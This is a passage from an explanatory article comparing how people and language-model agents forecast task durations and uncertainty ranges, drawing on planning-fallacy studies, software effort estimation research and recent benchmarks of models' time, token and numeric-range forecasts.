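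In a second study, 104 students each described one academic and one non-academic task they meant to finish in the next week. They expected the academic tasks to take 5.8 days, but these took 10.7. They expected the non-academic tasks, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, to take 5.0 days, but these took 9.2. Telling half of the students that the experimenters would check their forecasts for accuracy made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to look efficient.

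The students also said how certain they were of finishing by the date they had named, which is a fixed-horizon question with a horizon they chose themselves. They were 74% certain on average for the academic tasks and 70% for the others, but they finished only 37% and 43% of the tasks by those dates. In a third study, 78 students were 84% certain and 44% of them finished on time. Asking for a probability instead of a date therefore did not make these students realistic. This fits the earlier point that judging a range helps less when the judge also produced it, since a student who has just imagined finishing by Wednesday will probably think of the same plan when she judges how likely that is.

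Buehler and colleagues had the students in the third study think aloud while forecasting. About 74% of their thoughts were about the future, nearly all of them plans for getting the work done, and 7% were about past experience. In a fourth study, students told to connect relevant past experiences with their forecasts showed no optimistic bias. In a fifth, observers who forecast when someone else would finish were too pessimistic.

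Asking people for their deadline before they forecast may also change their forecasts. In the second study, students reported their deadlines only after forecasting. Their forecasts correlated weakly with the deadlines (0.23), although their actual finish dates correlated strongly with them (0.82). In the third study, students wrote the deadline down first. Their forecasts then correlated strongly with it (0.87), and they were late by only about a day on average. But students were not randomly assigned to one order or the other, and the projects in the third study were also due sooner, in 8 days instead of 13.

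In a later study by the same three psychologists, which Yudkowsky (2007) summarises in *Planning Fallacy*, students named the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. 13% of them had finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

Three quantiles are enough to separate bias from overprecision, at least roughly. Suppose the students' errors follow a bell curve on some scale. Since 13% finished by their 50% dates, those dates were 1.13 standard deviations below the middle of the curve. The 99% dates, which 45% met, were 0.13 below it. The two sets of dates were therefore 1.0 standard deviation apart, when they should have been 2.33 apart. So the students' dates were too early and less than half as spread out as they should have been. Linear interpolation between these two points, in standard deviations, predicts that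 20% would finish by their 75% dates, close to the 19% who did. If the students had corrected only their medians, about 84% would have met their 99% dates. This treats all the students as one forecaster and uses percentages from one study, but it suggests that correcting only their optimism would leave them overprecise.

The finding that people tend to finish later than they forecast is well replicated. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* found this in several groups of students, and *Backward planning*, a later article on reducing the effect, cites studies of personal, academic and work tasks. It is less clear that people underestimate the working time itself. Buehler and colleagues measured when students finished, which also depends on the days they spent on other things. In laboratory experiments by Handley and colleagues, people showed little sign of the planning fallacy and often overestimated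 how long a task would take. They underestimated only when a longer task followed a much shorter one. Language models that work as agents also tend to overestimate, so the human bias towards optimism is not a safe guide to their errors.

### Ranges for software projects

Software companies often plan with a minimum and a maximum number of working hours. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?*, searched more than 100 projects at six organisations for ranges they could compare with the hours actually spent. About 30% of the projects had used ranges for individual activities, but only three projects had recorded the actual hours in a way that allowed a comparison. Most of the developers who used ranges therefore had little chance to learn from them.

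In the three usable projects, the ranges contained the actual hours for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities. The companies had said only that the hours should be very unlikely to fall outside the range, so these were not 90% ranges. Thirteen student projects did use 90% ranges, which contained 62% of the outcomes. In an earlier experiment by Connolly and Dean, student programmers' 98% ranges contained the actual time in roughly 60% of cases. Ranges for software work seem to be too narrow, though the percentages vary a lot.

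The most striking figure from this research is also the weakest evidence, because it comes from a single project. Twenty software professionals read the specification of a finished project and gave 90% ranges for the total effort. Only two of the ranges contained the true figure of 2,400 hours. The project had taken about twice as long as the company originally estimated, and all twenty professionals put the most likely effort below 2,400 hours. A 10% hit rate on one project that overran this much is little evidence of how the same people would do over fifty. When they discussed the project in teams of four, two of the five team ranges contained the true figure. The team ranges were no wider in proportion to the estimates, so the improvement came from higher estimates.

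Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether the stated confidence level affects the width of the range. They asked four groups, 105 computer science students in total, to estimate an effort range for the same programming task, each group at a different confidence level. They measured width as the maximum minus the minimum, divided by the most likely effort. The median width was 0.8 in the group asked for 50% confidence and 0.7 in the groups asked for 75%, 90% and 99%. If 0.8 is the right width for 50% confidence and effort is normally distributed, the 99% ranges should have been about 3.1 wide.

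Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's rule of thumb for software work is that the range between people's minimum and maximum estimates contains 50–70% of outcomes, almost regardless of the confidence level requested. The same ranges therefore look about right if the experimenter asked for 50% and badly overconfident if the experimenter asked for 99%. They suggest that "ignorance of confidence levels" is often a better description than overconfidence. Jørgensen and colleagues expect that people asked for both a 50% and a 99% range for the same task would make the 99% range wider, as the students did when they gave ranges for country populations.

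Developers also have a practical reason to keep their ranges narrow. One told the researchers that a very wide range "will be interpreted as a total lack of competence". Another part of the research suggests he may well be right. Software managers compared two hypothetical developers who both gave 90% ranges. One gave wide ranges that contained the actual effort 80% of the time, and the other gave narrow ranges that contained it 60% of the time. Most of the managers preferred the second developer, and most even thought he knew more about how uncertain the task was. Managers therefore reward the preference for informative answers that people bring to the laboratory.

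### Giving people the bounds

In *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, Jørgensen proposes that someone other than the estimator choose a minimum and maximum effort, based on what matters for the plan or the bid. The estimator then judges how likely the actual effort is to fall outside that range. This method, called interval evaluation, made people much less overconfident in questions about populations. Jørgensen and Teigen also propose it for software work in *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty*.

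According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, several studies found much less overconfidence when the bounds were as wide as half to double the estimate. Narrow bounds brought no such improvement. Developers thought the actual time was at least 60% likely to be within 10% of their estimate, but this happened in only 15% of projects.

The success with wide bounds may be partly a coincidence. On the bug-fix curve, the range from half to double the median holds 68% of outcomes, while the range within 10% of the median holds 11%. Someone who answers 65% for both ranges would seem well calibrated on the first but far too confident on the second. When people produce a range themselves, they pay little attention to the percentage it is supposed to cover. If they pay equally little attention to the width of a range they are given, they will do well only when the bounds happen to suit their usual answer.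 A fair test would give the same people both narrow and wide bounds and check whether their probabilities change enough.

A study by Gruschke and Jørgensen came close to this test. For each of five programming tasks, developers forecast how long the work would take and judged how likely the actual time was to fall within 90–110%, 60–150% and 50–200% of their forecast. Then they did the task and learned how far off they had been. They were strongly overconfident even though they were answering probability questions. Other developers, who did none of the work, saw one developer's forecasts and actual times for the first three tasks and judged the remaining two. Their probabilities were highly accurate. The study had only five student developers and ten professionals, but its results are consistent with the planning fallacy studies. Who answers, and what they look at first, may matter more than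 whether they answer with a range or a probability.

Feedback helps more when people have no stake in the work. Jørgensen and Teigen asked software professionals to forecast the durations of thirty tasks that other developers had already completed, and told them the actual time after each forecast. Their 90% ranges contained 64% of the actual times for the first ten tasks, 70% for the next ten and 81% for the last ten. The ranges improved but were still too narrow after feedback on twenty tasks.

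In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's own method, forecasters instead recall their past errors. Suppose a developer estimates 10 hours for a new task and recalls that two in ten similar tasks took less than 90% of her estimates for them, and eight in ten took less than 150%. The 20% quantile is then 9 hours and the 80% quantile is 15. A log-normal curve through these two points has a median of 11.6 hours and a 90% range of about 7 to 19. She doesn't have to imagine an extreme outcome or decide what 95% certainty feels like. Her estimate can be a mode or a median, as long as her past estimates were the same kind. But the method only works if she remembers her errors correctly or wrote them down.

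### How long will it take, or how much can you do?

Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011), in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, found that people give mismatched answers to "How long will this work take?" and the inverse question, "How much of this work can you do in a given time?" The answers would match if people had a consistent idea of their own speed.

*Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed* (Fradera, 2011) describes one study in which students imagined that they had just read part of a book. Some estimated how long it had taken them to read two pages or 32. Others estimated how much they had read in three minutes or 48. The researchers put the questions in the past tense so that students would not set themselves ambitious targets. Students' estimates of time implied that they read faster when the text was long, while their estimates of the amount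 of text implied that they read faster when the time was short.

In a similar experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, students thought they could read four pages in five minutes but only ten pages in thirty minutes. The first answer implies 0.8 pages a minute and the second about 0.33.

The researchers then gave 94 IT professionals the description of a completed software project, divided into ten pieces. Those asked how much a developer could finish in 20 hours said about 20% of the project, and those asked about 100 hours said about 50%. These answers imply total times of 100 and 200 hours, respectively. When the professionals instead estimated how long two or five pieces would take, the amount of work made no difference to the implied speed. As a group they were too optimistic whichever question they answered, so the short period made an existing bias worse.

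Halkjelsvik and colleagues suggest that people underestimate large amounts of time or work relative to small ones. This would affect the implied speed, work divided by time, in opposite ways depending on the question. If people are asked how long an amount of work w will take, and their answers are proportional to wᵇ with b less than 1, the implied speed is proportional to w¹⁻ᵇ, which rises with the size of the task. If they are asked how much work they can do in a time t, and their answers are proportional to tᵈ with d less than 1, the implied speed is proportional to tᵈ⁻¹, which falls as the time gets longer. In the reading experiment, people estimated 2.5 times as many pages for six times as many minutes, which makes d about 0.5. The IT professionals estimated 2.5 times as much work for five times as many hours, which makes d a little under 0.6.

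Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik give another explanation in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*. In two of their studies, software professionals gave much lower estimates for the same work when asked how much they could complete in a fixed number of hours. Based on two more studies, the researchers classed this as an anchoring effect, in which the answer moves towards the number of hours in the question. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when the fixed period is short, because both predict that people will overestimate how much they can complete.

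The effect has held up in students and professionals and in more than one set of experiments. Similarly, an early study found that people with two hours and a list of twelve errands chose errands that would have taken about five hours. The exception seems to be software teams that check how much they finished in previous weeks before forecasting how much they will finish in the next one. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that those forecasts are fairly accurate, so the inverted question may reduce accuracy most when people have no records or ignore them.

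Like a fixed-horizon question, a question about how much work fits into 20 hours fixes a time, but it asks for an amount of work instead of a probability. Studies of this inverted question did not ask for probabilities, so they can't confirm the natural guess that a short horizon also makes people too confident of finishing by it.

### Hours, days and other numbers in the question

An experiment with 74 software professionals tested whether the unit used in a question affects time estimates. Half estimated two tasks in work-hours and half in workdays. The workday group also said how many work-hours they counted in a workday, so the researchers could convert their answers.

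| Task | Estimate in work-hours | Estimate in workdays, converted to hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 45 | 88 | 2.0 |
| Larger | 224 | 335 | 1.5 |

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen offer two reasons why the unit of time in a question affects people's estimates. People react to the size of the number as well as the duration it represents, so 40 hours feels longer than five workdays and seems to leave room for more work. They also take the unit as a hint about the size of the job, since someone who asks how many months it will take usually expects it to be big.

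This experiment is the only direct evidence for software estimates. *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments* also reports higher estimates with larger units. In a study of trial judges, hypothetical prison sentences for the same crimes averaged 9.7 years when set in years and 66 months (5.5 years) when set in months. The unit does not seem to matter when the time is fixed and people estimate the work. Students in an unpublished study expected to read about nine pages whether the question said "half an hour" or "30 minutes". A factor of 1.5 to 2 from the unit alone is large when comparing studies, and studies of language models use different units. Garikaparthi's prompt asked for seconds and AgentTime's for minutes.

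Any other number in the question can influence estimates in the same way. In one experiment, software professionals read that the customer expected a task to take 800, 40 or 4 hours, and were told to ignore this expectation. Their median estimates were 300, 100 and 60 hours respectively, compared with 160 hours in a group that saw no expectation. Even the absurdly low figure of 4 hours reduced the estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen regard anchoring as one of the most reliable effects in the field, although it was somewhat weaker in an experiment that paid real companies to estimate real projects. In that experiment, a short deadline had the strongest effect.

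This is a particular problem for fixed-horizon questions because they have to state a duration. A forecaster who is asked "Will you finish within 30 minutes?" can infer that somebody thinks 30 minutes is possible. A quantile question mentions only a percentage, so it provides less information about the duration.

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Katja Grace and colleagues compared quantile questions with fixed-horizon questions in surveys of AI researchers. Respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecasts are out of date, but the comparison of formats is still useful because each respondent got a randomly chosen format.

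*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. Some researchers gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and their median answer for 50% was 40 years. The others gave the probability that it would have happened within set numbers of years, and their median answer for 40 years was 30%. Asking about fixed years therefore produced later forecasts, as it did for most of the narrower tasks and occupations in the survey.

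The difference is hard to express in years without assuming a shape for the curve. If the second group's answer comes from a log-normal curve, a 30% chance at 40 years means a median of about 58 years with a log standard deviation of 0.7, or about 68 years with a log standard deviation of 1. Either way, the change in wording moved the date by roughly two decades.

Anchoring near zero is one possible explanation. People who count forward from the present may stop after too few years and so predict the event too early. *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now"* found this pattern, in that people asked for a number of units gave consistently lower answers than people asked for an end point. People who start from a probability of zero and move upwards may also stop too soon, and so underestimate the chance of the event by any given year. Together, these errors would produce the gap in the survey. Nobody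 has tested this explanation on the survey itself.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, another curve with a long right tail, to each person's three answers, and then averaged the curves of everyone in both groups. They used both formats again in the 2022 and 2023 surveys and pooled the answers in the same way. The average is a reasonable compromise, but readers who see only the pooled date cannot tell how much it depends on the wording. The average also doesn't show which group was better calibrated, because that would require many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

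## Language models asked for a single duration

Language models mostly overestimate how long their own tasks will take, in some tests by a factor of six, whereas people mostly underestimate. Much of the models' error may arise because they have very different information from, say, a student planning a thesis, although it looks like caution.

### What a model has to go on

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The time a model takes over a task is roughly

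T = N / v + W,

where N is the number of tokens it generates, v is its speed in tokens per second, and W is the time it spends waiting for tools and other programs. To work out T, a model would need some idea of all three.

Nothing in a model's input shows how fast the model runs. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which, with the same prompt, might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card or 8 seconds over the internet. Some companies also offer one model at several speeds. A model can draw on a great deal of human writing about how long things take people, and on the current time if a prompt or a tool supplies it.

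Waiting can take up a small part of an agent's total time or most of it. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which coding agents built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours, with the model working for only 26% of that time. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an early post from the AgentTime project, describes another set of coding tasks in which thinking and writing took up more than 80% of the time. So even an agent that knew its own speed would need to know a lot about its surroundings to convert tokens into minutes.

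Token use is also hard to predict. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *TokenCast* that it can differ by up to 30 times between runs of the same task. They had GPT-5.4 predict its own token use before it started on a set of real software bugs, and its predictions missed by 152,000 tokens on average. A statistical model they had trained on records of earlier runs did only slightly better, missing by an average of 144,000. Some of the error in any forecast made before a run starts probably comes from variation that can't be predicted from the task.

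### Tasks that take seconds

Garikaparthi tested four models on 68 short tasks, ranging from writing a "hello world" program to building a search-pattern engine. The answers took between 1 and 90 seconds. Each model first estimated how many seconds it would take, then did the task.

| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time | Correct on 11 counter-intuitive pairs |
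|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 45% |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 45% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave estimates that were much too long but tended to be longer for longer tasks. The two small open models came closer on the median, but their estimates were not reliably correlated with the actual times. OLMo's estimates averaged 1.8 times the actual duration for easy tasks and 0.39 times for very hard ones. A model can therefore have a median ratio of estimated to actual time near 1 even if it gives much the same answer for every task.

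Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort, a setting that makes it think for longer, improved its apparent accuracy. Its median estimate was 7.8 times too long at minimal effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra thinking making the real durations longer, and so closer to the estimates.

The result for Qwen's optional thinking mode is less clear. Thinking multiplied the model's output by three to five, yet the median estimate fell only from 0.78 to 0.59 of the actual time. The estimates seem to include some of the thinking time but not enough, whereas Garikaparthi concludes that the model ignores it. If the runs took three to five times as long, the estimates must have grown by roughly two to four times, or the ratio would have fallen much further. The correlation with actual time also rose, from 0.18 to 0.44.

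Feedback may improve estimates. Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, for instance that it had estimated 120 seconds and taken 28.8. Its estimates averaged 13.2 times the actual duration on five tasks before the feedback and 2.3 times on five new tasks afterwards. This is weak evidence because the tasks were different, and individual estimates were still off by factors of 2 to 4.

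A model that misjudges its speed might still correctly predict which of two tasks will take longer. On randomly chosen pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of 2 to 4, the models were almost always right. Garikaparthi then picked 26 pairs that were harder to rank, including 11 in which the task labelled as more difficult was quicker. GPT-5 got only 2 of those 11 right, which suggests that it was judging duration by difficulty.

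One model's score of 2 out of 11 is weaker evidence than it appears. In four of the 11 pairs, the two measured times were within 10% of each other, so which task took longer was close to a coin toss. The other three models scored about 50%. A single model that guesses has a 3.3% chance of scoring 2 or lower, but if four models guess, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one does that badly. The near-perfect scores on random pairs matter more for planning because they show that models can order tasks by duration when the differences are large.

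The last of these experiments gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six jobs that needed tools, such as building a web page or cleaning up old code. Garikaparthi sums up the errors as five- to tenfold. GPT-5 took 41 to 75 seconds per job, and its estimates were 5.9 to 9.5 times too long on five jobs and 26 times too long on the sixth. GPT-4o finished two jobs in about ten seconds each, after estimating 11 and 15 times as long. Its other four runs all lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, and it had underestimated three of them. That narrow range looks more like a time limit than coincidence, so these runs are weak evidence about whether GPT-4o can underestimate how long a job will take.

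### Forecasts for 222 longer tasks

Current agents do much longer jobs than these. The most recent measurements come from AgentTime, an October 2026 benchmark by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, whose tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to automated machine-learning research. They tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, programs that give a model its tools and pass it the results. Each agent forecast how long a task would take in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit. Its forecast therefore could not influence its work, unlike the forecasts of the project leaders who had an accuracy bonus.

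| Agent | Median forecast | Median natural runtime | Deviation factor | Forecasts too high | Average forecast ÷ runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 | 63% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 | 66% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 | 83% | 3 |

(The last column gives geometric means.)

All three agents have the same median forecast, but Fable's median runtime is about 2.2 times Sol's (13 to 6). Sol's average bias is larger than Fable's by nearly the same factor, about 2.3 (3 to 1.3). So Sol looks like the worse forecaster almost entirely because it works faster.

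The harness doesn't seem to affect the forecasts either. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that Sol and an earlier Fable model gave much the same forecasts in Codex and in Claude Code, even though Sol took about 2.5 times as many steps in Claude Code. The forecasts appear to depend on the task and hardly at all on which model does it or how.

Fable's remaining overestimate is small enough that it may not be a bias. The prompt did not specify a median or a mean, so a forecaster could reasonably give the mean. On the bug-fix curve the mean is 1.28 times the median, and a forecaster who always gave it would be too high 64% of the time. Fable's figures are 1.3 and 63%. The match could be a coincidence, and Fable's errors on individual tasks are far larger than that forecaster's would be. Still, an average overestimate of 30% needs no special explanation, whereas Sol's threefold overestimate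 does.

Forecasting a duration is also a separate skill from working for a requested length of time. When a prompt asks Astra to work for a set period, its actual working time is typically within a factor of 1.2 of that period, but its forecasts of its own runtime are off by a factor of 2.9.

### A constant error or a flat answer

A forecaster who triples every duration and one who always says "an hour and a half" can have the same average error. Dividing by three fixes the first and does nothing useful for the second. To separate them, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit a straight line to the logarithms:

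log(forecast) = α + β · log(runtime) + error.

Equivalently, the forecast is about e^α × runtime^β. If β is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, and every forecast is off by the same factor, e^α. If β is 0, the forecast does not depend on the runtime.

The slopes were 0.89 for Fable (95% interval 0.78 to 0.99), 0.89 for Sol (0.78 to 1.01) and 1.12 for Astra (0.97 to 1.29). With a slope of 0.89, a tenfold increase in runtime multiplies the forecast by 7.8, so these agents distinguish short tasks from long ones. Sol's forecasts are off mostly by a constant factor.

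An earlier study by the same researchers found almost the opposite. It used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent is given a finished program and its documentation and must rebuild the program from scratch. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to give an estimate in the first line of their output before starting work.

| Agent | Average forecast | Average runtime | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Slope |
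|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 99 min | 85 min | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72 min | 17.5 min | 1% | 0.19 |

With these slopes, a tenfold increase in runtime multiplies the forecast by only 1.5 to 1.7. Both models mostly forecast around an hour and a half. Opus looks accurate because its runs happened to last about that long. On runs shorter than 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's.

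Run-to-run variation can also flatten the slope, even when the forecasts are as good as possible. Suppose a forecaster knows the typical time for every task exactly. The actual runtime still varies from run to run, so the longest runtimes in the data come partly from long tasks and partly from bad luck, which the forecast can't reflect. The expected slope is

β = s²(tasks) / ( s²(tasks) + s²(runs) ),

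where s²(tasks) is the variance of the log typical times and s²(runs) is the variance of the log runtime between runs of one task. If each task varies as much as the bug fix, with a log standard deviation of 0.7, and typical times differ between tasks by the same amount, this ideal forecaster gets a slope of 0.5. If typical times differ far more, with a log standard deviation of 2, the slope is 0.89, the figure for Fable and Sol.

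The slopes for Fable and Sol may not show any insensitivity. The ProgramBench slopes are harder to explain by variation between runs alone, because an ideal forecaster's slope would fall to 0.2 only if the variance between runs were four times the variance between tasks. Those forecasts were probably fairly flat as well.

Both results can be right. AgentTime mixes exam questions with jobs that take hours, so an agent can get a steep slope just by recognising which kind of task it has. ProgramBench contains only one kind of task, so that recognition doesn't help. An agent with a slope near 1 across 18 benchmarks may still be unable to tell a 20-minute bug fix from a 60-minute one, which is the distinction its user usually cares about. This explanation is only a guess, because the models and the way of asking also differed.

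In a follow-up on ProgramBench, neither Opus 5 nor Sol became consistently more accurate when given more information about the task. They made forecasts with only the task description, with the program's documentation added, and with both the documentation and the ability to explore the program with their tools. Sol's forecasts grew longer with more information, which moved them further from its runtimes of about half an hour.

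The factor by which Sol overestimates also varies between sets of tasks. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports an average overestimate of about 7 times on an earlier version of the AgentTime suite, compared with 3 times on the final version. Short exam questions made up about a third of the earlier tasks and a quarter of the final ones, and both models overestimated short tasks the most. This difference may explain only part of the drop, but dividing Sol's forecasts by three may not correct them for work unlike the tasks in the final suite.

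### Whose time the number describes

Models may simply be repeating how long a person would take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by changing one phrase in the question. In 4,100 fresh sessions without tools, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional".

They also needed to know how much a change of wording matters when it leaves the meaning alone.

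| Change in the question | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| From the model itself to a skilled human professional | about 4 times longer | about 3 times longer |
| Swapping "complete" and "finish" | 1.11 times | 1.07 times |
| From "a skilled human professional" to "a human expert" | 1.03 times | 0.97 times |

The person or system named in the question therefore affects the model's answer far more than the choice of synonym does. A model that only repeated human times would have given the same answer for itself and for a professional.

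The gap depended strongly on task length. On short tasks neither model expected to be faster than a human, while on long tasks the forecast gap grew to about tenfold. The largest gap was for rebuilding LuaJIT, a well-known piece of programming software. Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes (4,000 hours) for a human, and Sol forecast 240 and 250,000 minutes. When forecasting for a human, the models sometimes named the person who had originally written the program, so some of these numbers may draw on imperfect recall of its actual history. The main exception was OSWorld, where the tasks involve operating a desktop computer by sight and mouse, and both models expected human experts to do better.

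On short tasks, then, the forecasts could well be the times a human would need. On long tasks, they look more like human times reduced because a machine is doing the work. Both models forecast only slightly less time for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent", so the reduction isn't specific to the model. When Fable and Sol explained the forecasts for their own work, they listed technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents.

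A three- to fourfold discount is plausible. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can handle, reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents complete. But a correct ratio doesn't make either forecast accurate. If an agent is four times as fast as a professional and its forecasts reflect that ratio, then overestimating its own time threefold means overestimating the professional's time threefold as well.

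The wording experiment tested an older Fable model without tools, and it did not compare the model's forecasts for humans with the times humans actually took. It shows that a point estimate depends on whose time the question asks about, but not that asking about "you" produces an estimate of the model's own time. An estimate of "about two hours" in an agent's plan may therefore not refer to the agent's time, particularly if the plan doesn't specify who will do the work.

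### Too many minutes, too few tokens

People who forecast when someone else will finish a task are also too pessimistic, and a model with no memory of its own past runs might be in the same position as these outside observers. That would explain its overestimates without assuming a reversed planning fallacy caused by, for example, a habit of promising little and delivering early.

The models' explanations do not fit the human account very well. Students who thought about the steps of their plans forecast dates that were too early, while models that list the steps of a task forecast times that are too long. The direction of the error must also depend on how much time each step is given, and most of the training text about steps describes people carrying them out.

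Token forecasts are a better test of caution, because a cautious forecaster should overestimate tokens as well as minutes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models predicted their token use on 500 software bugs. The models could look through the code first. They consistently underestimated both the tokens they would read and the tokens they would write, and their predictions correlated weakly with actual use (0.39 at best).

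Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found the same tendency to underestimate in two other kinds of task, a box-pushing puzzle and questions that needed several searches. All five models they tested gave single-number token estimates that were too low more often than too high. The weaker models were more optimistic.

Models underestimate tokens, which looks like the ordinary planning fallacy, but overestimate minutes, which looks like the reverse. A simpler explanation than rashness about tokens and caution about time is that models lack a sense of scale in either unit. Human writing contains plenty of durations, but these are too long for a machine, and it contains very little information about how many tokens a job uses. An agent also rereads its whole growing record at every step, so its total token use rises much faster than the visible work suggests.

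If a model underestimates its tokens and overestimates its time on the same task, the two forecasts together imply that it writes much more slowly than it does. For example, if a model forecasts half the tokens it will write and three times the minutes it will take, and spends little time waiting for tools, the implied speed is one sixth of its real speed. But no single experiment has shown both errors. The token studies used different models and tasks from AgentTime, and none of them collected forecasts of both tokens and minutes from one model on the same task.

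Changing only the model's speed would be a more direct test. If forecasts depend on the task rather than the model's speed, a model running five times faster should give the same number of minutes and be further off. Giving the model its speed in tokens per second should help only if it can also predict how much it will write, and the token studies suggest that its prediction would be too low. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko propose both experiments as future work. Their existing results don't show whether the errors come from a wrong assumption about writing speed or a wrong estimate of how long tools take.

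## Language models asked for a range

A single forecast, such as 15 minutes, doesn't show how sure the model is, so some researchers ask for a range instead. They have mostly tested quantities other than durations, such as silver shortages, survey percentages and the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. In each of these tests, ranges meant to contain the true value at least 90% of the time did so less often than that.

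### Forecasts of numbers in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko built QuantSightBench from 1,000 questions about numbers in news articles from September 2025 to January 2026. One question was how far silver supply would fall short of demand in 2025, in millions of ounces (the answer was 117.6). They tested 11 models with training data from before September 2025. In the main test, a model could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a median and the lower and upper bounds of its 90% interval.

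No model reached 90% coverage. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 (76.4%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (75.3%). DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%, which is still above the 30% to 60% typical of people's 90% ranges, though people answered different questions. If the errors follow a bell curve and have no overall bias, Gemini's ranges were about three quarters as wide as they should have been, and DeepSeek's about half. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and all four companies have since released newer models, so current coverage may well be higher.

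Some of the questions were not really forecasts. One published example asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had already set at $300 billion a year in November 2024. A model with access to the answer can give a very narrow range and still be right, so coverage may have been lower on questions that were still open.

Coverage also depended on the size of the true value. When it was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time. When it was above 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. Some of this decline would appear even with perfect forecasts, because sorting questions by their outcomes groups the surprisingly high outcomes together. On the bug-fix curve, the accurate forecaster's range of 19 to 190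 minutes contains 90% of all outcomes but none of those above 190.

The size of a number also depends on its unit. The silver shortage is 117.6 in millions of ounces and 117,600,000 in ounces. Qin and Andriushchenko did not test whether changing the unit changes the coverage. Such a test would be useful for durations, since a prompt can ask for the same forecast in seconds or hours.

### Thinking longer and searching more

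In another test on the same benchmark, Qin and Andriushchenko gave four models background information instead of a search tool and varied their reasoning effort. Coverage for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points, and GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78%.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They requested a best estimate and a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. More reasoning effort had no consistent benefit, as it widened the intervals relative to the estimates but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value.

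The two studies tested some of the same models, so model generation can't explain most of the difference in coverage. Opus 4.5's 90% ranges contained 65% to 73% of the answers to the news questions, while its 95% ranges contained 43% of the population statistics. Coverage therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, and a figure from either study isn't a reliable guide to coverage for task durations.

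The wording of the population questions may have made the ranges narrower. Hobor and colleagues wanted to know how unsure the model was, but their published example asks for "a 95% confidence interval", a phrase statisticians use for the sampling error of a survey. If 20% of 500 respondents are very conscientious, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, no matter how little the model knows about Germans. A model that read the question this way would give a narrow range around a poor guess. Asking for a range that "contains the true value with 95% probability" avoids the problem.

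Effort levels in this study are also hard to compare because the models did not answer the same questions at each level. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions at low effort, mostly because it ran out of thinking tokens. Still, Hobor and colleagues report that *OpenEstimate* (2025), which scores a model's whole distribution with the CRPS, also found overconfidence in six models and little effect of reasoning effort.

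The studies also disagree about whether search helps. On the news questions, a search tool improved coverage, especially for weaker open-weight models. On the population questions, web search made the estimates worse overall, raising the median error by 140% for Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, although this was a small trial. The results may differ because news articles often contain a recent value of the number in question, whereas Hobor and colleagues calculated their statistics from raw data and chose ones that did not appear in published sources. A model could find only figures for something similar. An agent that searched the web to estimate how long its task would take would probably have the same problem, since it would mostly find how long the task takes people.

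### Do models widen their ranges when asked for more certainty?

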